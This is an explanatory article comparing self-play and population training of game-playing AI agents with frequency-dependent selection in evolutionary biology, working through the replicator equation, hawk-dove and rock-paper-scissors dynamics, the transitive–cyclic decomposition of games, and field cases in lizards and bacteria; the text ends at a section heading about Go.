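# Self-play, league training and autocurricula compared with frequency-dependent selection

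## Frequency-dependent selection and self-play in outline

Frequency-dependent selection is natural selection in which the fitness of a type depends on which other types are present and how common they are. Self-play is a method of training an artificial agent by having it play against current or past versions of itself. In both, success depends on the competition and also changes it. An animal that does well because it is rare leaves more offspring, and then its kind is no longer rare. In self-play, a program that learns to beat its latest opponent soon meets one that has learned the same tactics.

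Biologists have studied the mathematics of such situations since the 1970s, largely with game theory, the study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. AI developers have trained systems for board games and video games through self-play or competition within a population of learners, and in 2025 and 2026 they applied the same approach to language models. The central difficulty already appears in the biological models, which are simpler.

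### Fitness, rare types and common types

Fitness is a measure of what natural selection favours. Biologists define it in several ways, which Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026) compare in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*. Absolute fitness is the number of surviving offspring an individual can expect to leave over its life cycle. The Malthusian parameter is a growth rate, calculated as the birth rate minus the death rate. If the members of a lineage give birth at a rate of 0.2 and die at a rate of 0.1, each leaves two offspring on average, and the lineage grows at a rate of 0.1. In what follows, fitness means growth rate.

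In the simplest models, each type has a constant fitness, so a type that outbreeds its rivals when rare keeps outbreeding them as it becomes common, until it takes over. Under frequency dependence, a type's fitness can rise or fall as it becomes more common, so it can outbreed its rivals at some frequencies and not at others.

Frequency-dependent selection is negative when a type does better the rarer it is. *Perissodus microlepis*, a fish of Lake Tanganyika, lives by tearing scales off other fish. Some individuals have mouths that bend to the left and others to the right, and each attacks its prey mainly from one side. Prey fish learn to guard the side from which most attacks come, so the rarer type gets more meals and leaves more offspring. *An Evolutionary Hypothesis of Binary Opposition in Functional Incompatibility about Habenular Asymmetry* reports that the ratio of the two types swings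 between 65:35 and 35:65 as a result, with a period of four to five years. Neither side is better in itself. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, a review of how several forms persist in one species, calls this "basic rarity".

The fish is a textbook case, but it remains uncertain how far genes determine the bend of its mouth, according to *Genetic and environmental effects on the morphological asymmetry in the scale‐eating cichlid*. This matters because selection can only work on what offspring inherit. Biologists have modelled negative frequency dependence far more often than they have demonstrated it. A recent exception is *Negative frequency-dependent selection through pollen export* (McCarren, Saltini and colleagues, 2026), which studied plants whose flowers come in left-handed and right-handed versions. Pollen tends to pass between the two versions,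 and the paper combined a model with experiments to show how selection on pollen export keeps them equally common.

Frequency dependence is positive when a type does better the more common it is. Warning colours are the usual example. A predator that has bitten into a poisonous frog learns to avoid frogs that look like it, which protects frogs with the most common pattern but not a frog with a new one. The expected result, as *Unexpected colour pattern variation in mimetic frogs* explains, is a single warning signal in each population. Different regions can still settle on different signals, and *Balanced polymorphisms and their divergence in a Heliconius butterfly* mentions dozens of established colour patterns among these butterflies in the American tropics. *Diversity in warning coloration* reviews explanations for the many cases in which patterns vary even within one population, which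 predators' learning should have prevented.

### The replicator equation

The standard model of selection turns these verbal accounts into arithmetic. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, derive it for a very large population whose members meet in random pairs. Each meeting is a game, and each player receives a payoff, a number that depends on its own strategy and its opponent's. Let xᵢ be the share of type i in the population, fᵢ its average payoff against the current mixture of opponents, and φ the average payoff of the whole population. Then

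dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − φ)

In words, a type's share grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the population average, so types that are fitter than average become more common and those that are less fit become rarer. Some versions, including the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), divide the right-hand side by the average fitness, which changes the speed of change but not its direction. The equation describes only selection, without mutation or chance, so a type that is absent at the start stays absent.

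If every fᵢ is constant, evolution fits the familiar picture of a climb up a hill. Average fitness φ rises at a rate equal to the variance of fitness in the population. Variance is never negative, so φ never falls, and it stops rising when all remaining individuals have the same fitness.

With frequency dependence, fᵢ changes as the shares change, and the guarantee no longer holds. Nowak and Sigmund (2004), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Biological Games*, object to the hill metaphor because it suggests solid ground, whereas a population that moves across its fitness landscape also reshapes it. Their example is the height of trees. A tree's gain from being tall depends on the height of its neighbours, so each taller generation changes the value of height for the next.

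### Hawks and doves

A simple game shows how far the result of frequency-dependent selection can be from a steady rise in fitness. Two animals compete for a resource. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and a dove retreats as soon as its opponent attacks. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win the resource or be injured. When two doves meet, they share it. If the resource adds 2 to an animal's payoff and an injury subtracts 4, a hawk that meets another hawk gains 2 half the time and loses 4 half the time, for an average of −1.

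| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk earns | −1 | 2 |
| A dove earns | 0 | 1 |

If a share p of the population are hawks, a hawk earns −1 with probability p and 2 with probability 1 − p, for an average of 2 − 3p. A dove earns 1 − p on average. These averages are equal when p = 1/2. Hawks do better and spread when p is below 1/2, and doves do when it is above. The replicator equation for this game is dp/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), and any starting mixture that contains both types moves toward half hawks and half doves.

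The average payoff is 1 − 2p². It is close to 1 when nearly all the animals are doves, 0.875 when a quarter are hawks, and 0.5 at the resting point, where half are hawks. Selection favours the more successful type at every moment, yet it halves the average payoff. A population of doves alone has the highest average, but a single hawk is enough to start the decline. The average falls because the mixture of opponents changes, while the payoff table stays the same.

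It is worth seeing where the loss comes from. When a tenth of the population are hawks, the spread of the better type pushes the average up at a rate of 0.058, just as it would if fitness were constant. But each new hawk also makes life worse for everyone it meets, and this pulls the average down at a rate of 0.086. The second effect wins. From the other side the average improves: a population of 90 percent hawks starts at −0.62 and recovers to 0.5. So selection does not minimize average fitness here any more than it maximizes it. (Some other quantity may still rise throughout; in this game p(1 − p) does.)

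Huang, Werner and Traulsen (2012), in *The impact of random frequency-dependent mutations on the average population fitness*, tested how often a mutation lowers average fitness when its payoffs are drawn at random. They started with a population of one type, introduced one mutant, and followed the replicator equation to the new equilibrium. Let θ be the chance that a newly drawn payoff is higher than what the residents earn among themselves. Under constant fitness, a mutation raises the average with probability θ and never lowers it. Under frequency dependence, it raises the average with probability 2θ² − θ³ and lowers it with probability θ − 2θ² + θ³. For θ = 0.1, the average rises in 1.9 percent of cases and falls in 8.1 percent; in the other 90 percent the mutant dies out. Falls outnumber rises until θ reaches about 0.29, and biologists usually regard small values as realistic. The payoffs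 were all drawn independently, which is an extreme assumption. If a mutant's payoffs against different opponents resembled one another, the results would lie somewhere between these figures and the constant case.

Chance matters too, since real populations are finite. Smith and colleagues simulated hawks and doves with random births and deaths, a prize of 2 and injury penalties from 2.25 to 5.75. A newly arrived type often died out at once. If it became established, its numbers fluctuated around a steady level for some time before chance eliminated it. The same review explicitly declines to claim that evolution maximizes fitness under any of the definitions it covers.

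### Equilibrium and stability

If the end point of selection is not the best state for the population, some other description of it is needed. Game theory supplies one. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, possibly random mixtures, from which no player gains by changing alone. Playing hawk half the time is an equilibrium strategy in the game above: against an opponent who does the same, hawk and dove both earn 0.5, so there is nothing to gain by switching. Playing dove all the time is not, because against a dove it pays to be a hawk. (There are also two lopsided equilibria, with one player always a hawk and the other always a dove, but animals that meet at random in a single population have no way to settle who takes which part.)

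The Nash condition alone does not explain why a mutant with a different mixture of hawk and dove fails to spread, because hawk, dove and every mixture of the two earn the same against the half-and-half strategy. In the 1970s, John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the slightly stronger concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that a small group of mutants cannot invade once everyone else has adopted it. Such a strategy must do at least as well against itself as any mutant does against it. If a mutant does equally well, the stable strategy must do better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself.

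The half-and-half strategy passes the test. It earns −0.5 against a pure hawk, where another hawk would earn −1, and 1.5 against a pure dove, where another dove would earn 1. Against a mutant that plays hawk with probability q, it earns 2(q − 1/2)² more than the mutant earns against itself, a positive margin for every q other than one half.

Stability in this sense does not guarantee a good outcome. Nowak and Sigmund point out that all the players might be better off if they changed strategy together, but selection cannot produce a coordinated change. Some games also have no evolutionarily stable strategy. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but a population may never reach it. In contests that resemble rock-paper-scissors, which biologists have found in lizards and bacteria, the shares of the types can cycle instead. Hofbauer and Sigmund survey many rules of adaptation besides the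 replicator equation and report that every reasonable one fails to reach a Nash equilibrium in some game.

### Training against an opponent that learns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called a policy, which is usually a neural network. In each round of training, the agent acts, the environment returns a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the network to make actions that led to more reward more likely. In a game, the reward is typically the payoff, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Developers periodically save a frozen copy of the agent, called a checkpoint.

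When an agent learns to find its way out of a maze, the walls stay where they are however good the agent becomes. Every policy therefore has one fixed score, its expected reward in that maze, and training tries to raise it. If a later checkpoint scores higher than an earlier one, it is better and remains so as training continues. This corresponds to constant fitness. Hofbauer and Sigmund remark in passing that a game with only one player reduces to an optimization problem.

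A chess program that trains against one frozen rival also faces a fixed task, because the rival, like the walls of the maze, never changes. The task stops being fixed when the opponent also learns. In self-play the opponent always learns, because it is the agent itself, either in its current form or from an earlier checkpoint.

The hawk-dove game illustrates the difference. A policy for this game can be a single number, p, the probability of playing hawk. Against a frozen opponent that always plays dove, its expected reward is 1 + p, so training raises p to 1 and the reward to 2, where both stay. In self-play, the opponent is a current copy of the policy, and each update shifts p towards whichever action earns more against that copy. Hawk earns more while p is below one half, so p rises, and the copy's p rises with it. If the policy starts by nearly always playing dove, training ends with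 p at one half and the reward down from about 1 to 0.5. Each update improved the policy against its opponent at the time, just as each hawk had an advantage in the population at the time.

Most well-known self-play systems play zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. In a symmetric zero-sum game, a policy playing a current copy of itself must average exactly zero whatever its skill, so this reward can't show whether the policy has improved. Researchers have to measure improvement against other opponents, and the result can depend on which ones they choose.

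The two fields are mathematically close enough that one formalism can serve both. In *Disc Game Dynamics*, Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) describe each competitor by a list of attributes, such as the body mass and age of an elephant seal or the parameters of a policy network, and use a function to turn two such lists into a payoff. They write that a population under frequency-dependent selection may well shift towards its fitter types, but "it does not optimize any fixed objective", because the objective changes along with the population.

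People often describe training an AI system as optimizing one fixed target. This is accurate for the agent in the maze but debatable for self-play. The rules of chess and the reward for winning stay the same throughout training, as the hawk-dove payoffs did, and the game has a Nash equilibrium from the start, whether or not anyone finds it. But the score that each update raises depends on an opponent that earlier updates helped to create.

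## How the opponent enters the training objective

A single function is enough to describe how the score depends on the opponent. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, treat a game as a function φ(v, w) that takes two agents and returns the result for the first. (From here on, φ stands for the game and no longer for average fitness.) Each agent is a list of numbers, typically the weights of its neural network. The result is positive if v tends to beat w, negative if v tends to lose, and zero if they are evenly matched. It could be v's probability of winning minus one half, or the logarithm of the odds that v wins. The game is zero-sum and both players have the same role in it, so

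φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v)

Hence φ(v, v) = 0. Chess fits this description if the players draw lots for white. The hawk-dove game does not, because two hawks that meet both lose on average. Researchers can estimate any single value of φ by having two agents play many games, although nobody could tabulate φ for all possible chess networks.

### One objective for each opponent

If the opponent w stays fixed, φ(v, w) depends only on v and becomes an ordinary objective, a number that training can increase. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), who train simulated robots at sumo, fencing, air hockey and boxing, explain that a fixed opponent reacts to each situation with fixed probabilities, so one can average over its reactions and count them as part of the environment. This leaves a problem for one agent, like the maze. A different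 opponent gives a different objective, so one game contains as many objectives as there are possible opponents.

Self-play moves through these objectives one after another. It needs a starting agent v₁ and some training method, such as reinforcement learning, that can usually find a slightly better agent for a given objective. The loop is then:

1. Freeze a copy of v₁ as the opponent. The objective is φ(v, v₁), on which v₁ itself scores zero.
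2. Train until a new agent, v₂, scores above zero by some small margin, which means that it beats the copy.
3. Replace the frozen opponent with a copy of v₂. The objective is now φ(v, v₂), on which v₂ scores zero.
4. Train until a new agent, v₃, beats v₂, and continue in the same way.

Each objective lasts for one update. If the updates are very small, the loop becomes continuous, and Lechon-Alonso and colleagues write it as an equation in which the agent's parameters move in the direction that increases φ(v, w) fastest as v changes, with w held at the agent's current value. If w changed with v, φ(v, v) would stay at 0 and there would be no direction to follow.

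Nothing in the loop guarantees that v₃ beats v₁. Self-play rests on the assumption that a win over the latest version is an improvement in general, and whether that is true depends on the game. Rho and colleagues checked this after training by playing the final version of each agent against its earlier checkpoints, with 1,000 games per pairing. Each final version won or drew more than half of its games against every checkpoint. However, their agents had trained against a mixture of past versions, which makes this result more likely than plain self-play would.

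### Transitive games

In the simplest case, every agent has a rating f, and the result of a match is the difference between two ratings:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

Balduzzi and colleagues call such a game transitive. If v₂ beats v₁ by 3 and v₃ beats v₂ by 2, then v₃ beats v₁ by 5. A stronger opponent lowers every agent's score by the same amount, so the agent that does best against one opponent does best against all of them. Training against a single frozen beginner therefore has the same solution as self-play. Self-play replaces its objective after every update, but the old and new objectives differ only by a constant. Each update therefore raises the same fixed function f, even though f does not appear in the training loop.

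Lechon-Alonso and colleagues prove the converse. If neither the best direction of change nor the rate of improvement along it ever depends on the opponent, and gradual changes can turn any agent into any other, then the game must be transitive. This is because adding up the improvements on the way from one agent to another gives each agent a rating. They conclude that learning of this kind is possible only for "an extremely limited subset of games".

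A transitive game corresponds to selection with constant fitness. The average payoffs of types v and w differ by f(v) − f(w) against any mixture of opponents, so the gap between their growth rates in the replicator equation does not depend on which types are common.

This definition of transitivity is stricter than the everyday one, which requires only that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, give a family of three-player games that meet only the everyday definition. In one, the first player beats each of the others 55 percent of the time, and the second beats the third 95 percent of the time. There is no cycle, and the first player is plainly the best. But the second player wins 70 percent of its games on average, compared with 55 percent for the first, and no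 set of ratings can reproduce these results from the differences between them.

### Monotonic games and the learning signal

Win probabilities cannot add up indefinitely, because they stop at 1. A more realistic class consists of monotonic games, in which the result is an increasing function of the difference in ratings. The standard example is the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. It predicts that

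P(v beats w) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(f(v) − f(w))/400))

The ratings still put all agents in one order, and the best direction of change is still the same against every opponent. What varies is how much a given improvement shows up in the results:

| Rating lead over the opponent | Chance of winning | Gain from 10 more rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 1.44 percentage points |
| 200 | 76.0% | 1.03 percentage points |
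| 400 | 90.9% | 0.46 percentage points |
| 800 | 99.0% | 0.05 percentage points |

An agent with an 800-point lead gains about one twenty-sixth as much from the same improvement as an agent with no lead. Reinforcement learning has to estimate from wins and losses which changes help, and an agent that wins 99 games in 100 whatever it does gets almost no information. Balduzzi and colleagues say that training against a fixed opponent works badly in monotonic games because the learning signal vanishes once the agent is far ahead. A far stronger opponent is no better, since the agent then loses nearly every game. Self-play keeps the agent in the top row of the table, where its average result stays at zero but the curve is steepest.

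The slope of the Elo curve is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of winning. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), which trains an agent for a card game, uses the same expression to choose opponents. It calculates the agent's average score x against each opponent over their last 50 games. In 70 percent of its choices, it draws an opponent with probability proportional to x(1 − x), apart from a small minimum weight, and in the other 30 percent it chooses uniformly among all candidates. Self-play needs no such rule, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes it as a natural curriculum because the opponents always match each other in skill.

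An experiment with Big 2, a four-player card game, suggests that a fixed opponent can have other drawbacks too. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) trained agents against their current selves, earlier checkpoints, or a fixed rule-based player called Smart. With the strongest training method, the self-play agent won 43.5 percent of its games against three Smart players, where an even match would give 25 percent. The agent with checkpoint opponents won 40.6 percent, and the one trained only against Smart did worst, at 37.8 percent. A vanishing signal can't explain this, because Smart was never hopelessly outclassed. Patwa suggests that a predictable opponent keeps leading the game into the same few situations. The evidence is thin because each figure comes from a single training run and 1,000 test games, and the gap between the first two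 could easily be chance. The self-play agent also held all four seats during training, so it collected far more examples per game than an agent with one seat and three Smart opponents.

In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested whether the Elo model fits eight datasets, including chess, Go, StarCraft, tennis and human votes on language models' answers, and rejected it for all eight. Elo and similar systems still predicted the next result better than more flexible systems on most of these datasets. Tang and colleagues attribute this largely to sparse data, since a model with one number per player needs fewer games to give usable estimates. Elo's success at prediction is therefore weak evidence that a game has no cycles.

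*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), by Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, shows that Elo's predictions add up exactly in log-odds. If A beats B three times in four and B beats C three times in four, the odds are 3 to 1 in each pairing, and Elo predicts that A will beat C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90 percent of the time. An Elo game is therefore a transitive game when measured in log-odds. Measuring it this way does not restore the learning signal, because the agent still learns from wins and losses.

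### Cyclic games and the decomposition theorem

In games at the other extreme, every agent's results average to zero over all opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues call these games cyclic, and rock-paper-scissors is a familiar example. Losses to some opponents cancel each agent's wins against others, so no agent is better than another overall, and a rating of average strength is useless.

Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic, but according to the central theorem of the 2019 paper, every symmetric zero-sum game of this kind is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic game. To prove this, give each possible opponent a weight and let f(v) be the weighted average result of v against all of them. The differences f(v) − f(w) form a transitive game, and subtracting it from φ leaves the cyclic game, in which every agent's average result is zero. This is because φ(v, w) averages to f(v)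 over the opponents w, and f itself averages to zero, since every win is another agent's loss. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that the split is unique, which is true once the weights are given.

The two parts are also orthogonal: multiply their values for each pair of agents, add up the products, and the total is zero. Their squared sizes therefore add up to that of the whole game, so one can work out how much of it is cyclic. (The formula for orthogonality in the 2019 appendix gives zero for any two games whatever. The 2018 paper has the usual formula, for finite populations.)

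An invented game makes the two parts visible. Each agent has a skill level and a symbol, either rock, paper or scissors. The result of a match is the difference in skill plus c times the outcome of rock-paper-scissors, which is +1, 0 or −1. One more unit of skill adds 1 to the result against everybody. A switch from rock to paper has a different effect against each opponent, shown here for agents of equal skill:

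| Opponent | Result with rock | Result with paper | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | +c | +c |
| Paper | −c | 0 | +c |
| Scissors | +c | −c | −2c |

If the three symbols are equally common at every skill level, the changes average to zero. The rating f is then skill measured from the average, and the symbols account for all of the cyclic part.

In self-play, however, an agent that plays rock meets only rock. Switching to paper earns it c, the same as raising its skill by c, so the reward doesn't distinguish between the two changes. If the switch is easier to learn, the agent will probably learn it first. (The next section covers repeated switching.) When two agents' skills differ by more than c, the more skilful one wins whichever symbols they play, so the symbols can decide a match only between agents of similar skill. Self-play always pairs such agents, which keeps the learning signal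 strong but also gives the cyclic part its greatest influence.

The split also depends on the weights. Suppose half of the population plays scissors and a quarter plays each of the other symbols. At equal skill, rock earns c/4 on average, paper −c/4 and scissors 0, so rock looks like the best symbol although the rules are the same. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) warns about this effect in tournaments, where a rock player can get a high Elo rating if more scissors players enter. If the weights are the current shares of the population, f(v) is the fitness in the replicator equation used in biology.

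*Priority Coordination Games* (2026) finds a similar division in a different class of games, in which agents in a network choose a priority level and gain by overtaking their neighbours. Suppose there are ten levels, and an agent with four neighbours moves up two levels. If its neighbours' levels were random, it would overtake 0.8 neighbours on average, which counts as general progress. If it actually overtakes two neighbours, the other 1.2 comes from its neighbours' particular levels.

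Real programs show both parts. In 2018, Balduzzi and colleagues examined published results for two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and a rival program called Zen. The version with a value network, which judges positions, beat the version with a policy network, which proposes moves, in 70 percent of games. The policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version 60 percent of the time. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite for two of the three pairings. When the researchers added two numbers per program to describe the cyclic part, the ratings gave the right favourite for all three and predicted that the value version would beat the policy version 72 percent of the time.

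A cyclic part does not always mean there is a strategy cycle. In Bertrand and colleagues' three-player example, with equal weights and results measured as the probability of winning minus one half, the decomposition leaves a cyclic part of 0.15 in each pairing, although the first player beats both of the others. The rating f ranks the second player highest, as Elo does. An average over opponents can therefore fail to rank first a player that nobody beats.

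The theorem also has uses outside games. Developers often train language models with a reward model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. The usual kind gives each answer a single number, as Elo does for players. Huang, Li and colleagues added a cyclic part to represent cases where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. With a small model, this produced a modest gain of 1.23 percent on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark.

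### From a landscape to a gamescape

In a transitive game, all the objectives agree up to a constant, so training is like climbing a single landscape whose height is f. In a monotonic game, the uphill direction is still the same against every opponent, but the slope is gentler when the opponent is much weaker or stronger. If a game has a cyclic part, the uphill direction can change with the opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues replace the landscape with a "gamescape", the set of all the objectives φ(v, w), one for each opponent w, and all their weighted mixtures. A mixture is the objective of an agent that meets several opponents with given probabilities.

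Since the full gamescape involves infinitely many agents, the 2019 paper uses an empirical version. In this version, n agents play each other, and each agent's results form a row of n numbers, which is treated as a point in space. The empirical gamescape is these points and everything between them. Three agents in a transitive game with ratings 1, 2 and 3 have the rows (0, −1, −2), (1, 0, −1) and (2, 1, 0). The middle row is the average of the other two, so the points lie on a line. Rock, paper and scissors have the rows (0, −1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 1, 0), which form a triangle. The game with skill and symbols gives a triangular prism, whose length depends on the range of skill and whose width depends on c. In one example, which the paper compares to a cigar, skill runs from −100 to 100 and the cyclic part adds at most 1 to any result.

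Adding a second copy of scissors would change the average ratings but not the triangle, so the gamescape is a steadier basis for judging progress. In a purely cyclic game, overall improvement has no meaning for a single agent, but we can still compare populations. Balduzzi and colleagues compare two populations by how they score when each plays its best mixture of agents against the other. They prove that a population whose gamescape contains another's does at least as well against any third population. They therefore propose enlarging the gamescape instead of searching for one best agent. Policy-space response oracles, a family of algorithms that add agents to a population one by one, can do this.

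Enlarging the gamescape is an imperfect goal on its own. *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (2023) constructs games in which the agent that enlarges the gamescape is not the best one to add for lowering exploitability, the amount that a best-responding opponent could win. The empirical gamescape also covers only the agents that have played. In a population of rock and paper players, paper looks better, and the results form a line as they would in a transitive game. The triangle appears only when someone plays scissors. An agent that seems to be beaten for good may therefore belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has found yet. Balduzzi and colleagues accept that no finite set of agents can rule this out without further assumptions about the game.

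## Why training can go round in circles, and how often games allow it

Self-play can win every round and still get nowhere. Balduzzi and colleagues show this with the disc game, in which each agent is a point v = (v₁, v₂) in a disc around the origin. When v meets w, the result for v is

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

This equals the distance of v from the centre, times the distance of w from the centre, times the sine of the angle between them. It is positive when v lies less than half a turn clockwise from w and negative when v is less than half a turn anticlockwise. Every agent except the one at the centre therefore beats half of the disc and loses to the other half. Three agents a third of a turn apart play rock-paper-scissors. They form a strategy cycle, a closed chain in which each strategy beats the one before it and the first beats the last.

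### One lap of the disc game

Suppose self-play starts from the agent (1, 0). Against a frozen copy w, the result φ(v, w) rises fastest when v moves in the direction (w₂, −w₁), a quarter turn clockwise from w. For w = (1, 0) this is (0, −1), so a step size of 0.1 gives the new agent (1, −0.1). It beats the old one by 1 × 0 − (−0.1) × 1 = 0.1. The next update moves the agent in the direction (−0.1, −1) to (0.99, −0.2), which beats (1, −0.1) by 0.101. Every update turns the agent clockwise by 5.7 degrees, and each new version beats the one before it.

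| Updates | Total turn | Result against the previous version | Result against the starting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6° | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 16 | 91° | +0.12 | +1.08 |
| 31 | 177° | +0.13 | +0.06 |
| 32 | 183° | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| 47 | 268° | +0.16 | −1.26 |
| 63 | 360° | +0.19 | −0.01 |

In the third column, the agent wins by slightly more each time, so that column alone would suggest steady success. But in the last column, its results against its starting version improve for 16 updates and then get worse, and it loses to that version from the 32nd update on. After 63 updates, it points in almost exactly the same direction as at the start.

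It has also become easier to exploit. The agent at the centre draws with everyone, so it is the Nash equilibrium of this game. The most that any opponent can win against v is the distance of v from the centre times the radius of the disc. Because each update is a short straight step, it carries the agent slightly outside its circle, and the distance grows by 0.5 percent per update, or 37 percent in a lap. (The disc has to be large enough for this; otherwise the agent runs into the edge.)

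Smaller steps reduce the drift, but the agent still circles. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues solve the continuous version of self-play and find that the agent moves in a perfect circle at constant speed. If a group of agents trains at once, each against the group's average, the centre of the group circles just as a single agent would. Training longer in each round doesn't help either. An agent that finds the best response to its predecessor jumps a quarter turn around the circle, so the second new agent draws with the starting one and the third loses to it.

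The same paper proves that essentially every symmetric zero-sum game is a sum of disc games, once the agents are described by suitable coordinates. This includes transitive games. If each agent with rating f has the coordinates (f, 1), the formula gives the difference between two agents' ratings. These agents all lie on a straight line that passes to one side of the centre, so self-play moves along the line towards higher ratings. Self-play can go round in circles only if there are agents on all sides of the centre.

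### Populations that never settle

Selection in a population can go round in the same way. Let r, p and s be the shares of rock, paper and scissors players, with a payoff of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A rock player earns s − p on average, and the average payoff of the whole population is zero, so the replicator equation becomes

dr/dt = r(s − p), dp/dt = p(r − s), ds/dt = s(p − r)

The three growth rates, s − p, r − s and p − r, add up to zero, so the product r × p × s never changes. If the population starts with 50 percent rock and 25 percent each of paper and scissors, the product is 1/32. The equal mixture has a product of 1/27, so the population never reaches it. The population also never loses a type, since the product would then be zero. Paper spreads because rock is common, then scissors spreads, then rock again, and each share swings between 19 and 50 percent forever.

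Although the population at any given moment does not match the Nash equilibrium, its average over a whole lap does. Rock's share ends the lap where it began, so its growth rate, s − p, must average zero, and so must the growth rates of paper and scissors. The three types therefore have equal average shares of one third each.

This behaviour is typical of zero-sum games. Mathematicians had already shown that, with a finite number of strategies, the replicator equation behaves like a frictionless pendulum whenever some equilibrium uses every strategy. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues collect these results and extend them to traits that vary continuously, such as body size. They prove that the population is Poincaré recurrent, meaning that from almost every starting point it keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it began.

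The proof needs two facts that hold in suitable coordinates. First, some quantity stays constant, as the product did above, and this confines the population to a bounded region. Second, the motion preserves volume, so a cloud of starting populations may stretch and fold but never shrinks. A cloud that moves forever through a bounded region without shrinking has to overlap places it has already been. Preserving volume also explains why populations don't converge on the equilibrium, since a cloud that converged on a point would have to shrink. Each path is a closed loop if a single disc game describes the whole contest, but with more than one, the cycles can be irregular and even chaotic.

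If no equilibrium uses every strategy, selection eliminates at least one inferior strategy. The survivors keep cycling unless only one remains.

A recurrent population also has no hidden measure of progress like the one in the hawk-dove game, p(1 − p). No continuous function of the shares can rise steadily, because the population keeps returning to nearly the same shares, which brings the function back to nearly the same value.

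These theorems assume an infinite population, continuous time and payoffs that cancel exactly. In discrete generations the shares spiral outwards, much as the disc-game agent did. If a win adds more than a loss takes away, the product r × p × s rises and the population settles at the equal mixture. If a win adds less, the product falls, and each swing brings some type closer to extinction. Cycles continue at a constant size only when the two amounts are equal, so we can't predict from the equation alone what will happen in nature.

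### Lizards and bacteria

Male side-blotched lizards in the Coast Range of California have orange, blue or yellow throats, and each colour has a different mating strategy. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively fitted a game-theory model to field data on them in *The rock–paper–scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies* (1996). Orange males are aggressive, hold large territories with many females and dominate blue males. Blue males guard their mates, which is effective against yellow males. Yellow males hold no territory and sneak onto other males' territories. They have the throat colour of receptive females and copy the head movements females use to reject a male, according to the UC Santa Cruz lecture notes *The Evolutionary Stable Strategy (ESS)*. This fools orange males but not blue ones.

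So orange beats blue, blue beats yellow and yellow beats orange. *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* confirmed this pattern with a broader measure of fitness, using records of one population from 1990 to 2013 and three experimental populations. In the wild, the colours go through a full cycle in about five years.

*The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game* (Corl, Guzman and colleagues, 2026) found that the lizards have only two inherited types, though biologists had modelled them as three for decades. Orange and blue males differ in a stretch of DNA next to a single gene. All 44 orange males sampled had two copies of the orange version, and 42 of 45 blue males had at least one copy of the blue version. Yellow males had no version of their own. An estimated 91 percent of them carry the blue version, and they seem to turn yellow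 when they fail to get a territory. Some later turn blue if a territory falls vacant. Fourteen years of field surveys support this account, since blue and yellow males became more common in the same years, while orange males became less common.

The new genetics changes the expected dynamics. In simulations with three inherited types, a cycle took 44 generations, far too long to explain the five-year cycles seen in the field. One version of the two-type model cycled every six generations, but other versions did not cycle at all. In populations of 100, the three-type model lost one of its gene versions by chance within 1,000 generations in 91 percent of runs. The two-type model did so in only 3 percent of runs when 40 percent of the males with the blue version became yellow. The lizards do play rock-paper-scissors, but the replicator equation with three fixed types is a poor model of them.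 Corl and colleagues add that climate and selection on females may contribute to the cycles.

In a more direct experiment, described in *Local dispersal promotes biodiversity in a real-life game of rock-paper-scissors*, Kerr, Riley and colleagues (2002) grew three strains of *Escherichia coli* together. One strain produces colicin, a poison that kills the sensitive strain. The resistant strain survives the poison and grows faster than the producer because it doesn't use resources to make colicin. The sensitive strain grows faster than the resistant one because resistance also slows growth.

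All three strains persisted on plates where the bacteria kept their neighbours from one transfer to the next. In shaken flasks, and on plates where the researchers mixed the bacteria at each transfer, the producer wiped out the sensitive strain and the resistant strain then displaced the producer. Without mixing, the strains form patches whose borders move, and a strain that disappears from one place survives in another. In simulations on EvoLudo, a website about evolutionary games, the three types likewise follow one another across a grid in travelling waves if individuals interact only with their neighbours.

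It is less clear how common such cycles are in nature. Corl and colleagues call examples in other species rare. *Rock-scissors-paper and the survival of the weakest* reports that competitive cycles are fairly rare among land plants but common among marine organisms that live fixed in one place. The "survival of the weakest" in its title means that the least competitive of the three species in a cycle is expected to have the largest population. The equations above can illustrate this. If rock wins only half a point from scissors and the other results stay the same, the equilibrium shares change from a third each to 40 percent rock, 40 percent scissors and 20 percent paper. Rock becomes more common despite competing less well, because scissors loses less to rock and so holds down paper, which beats rock.

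### A cycle of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies in Go

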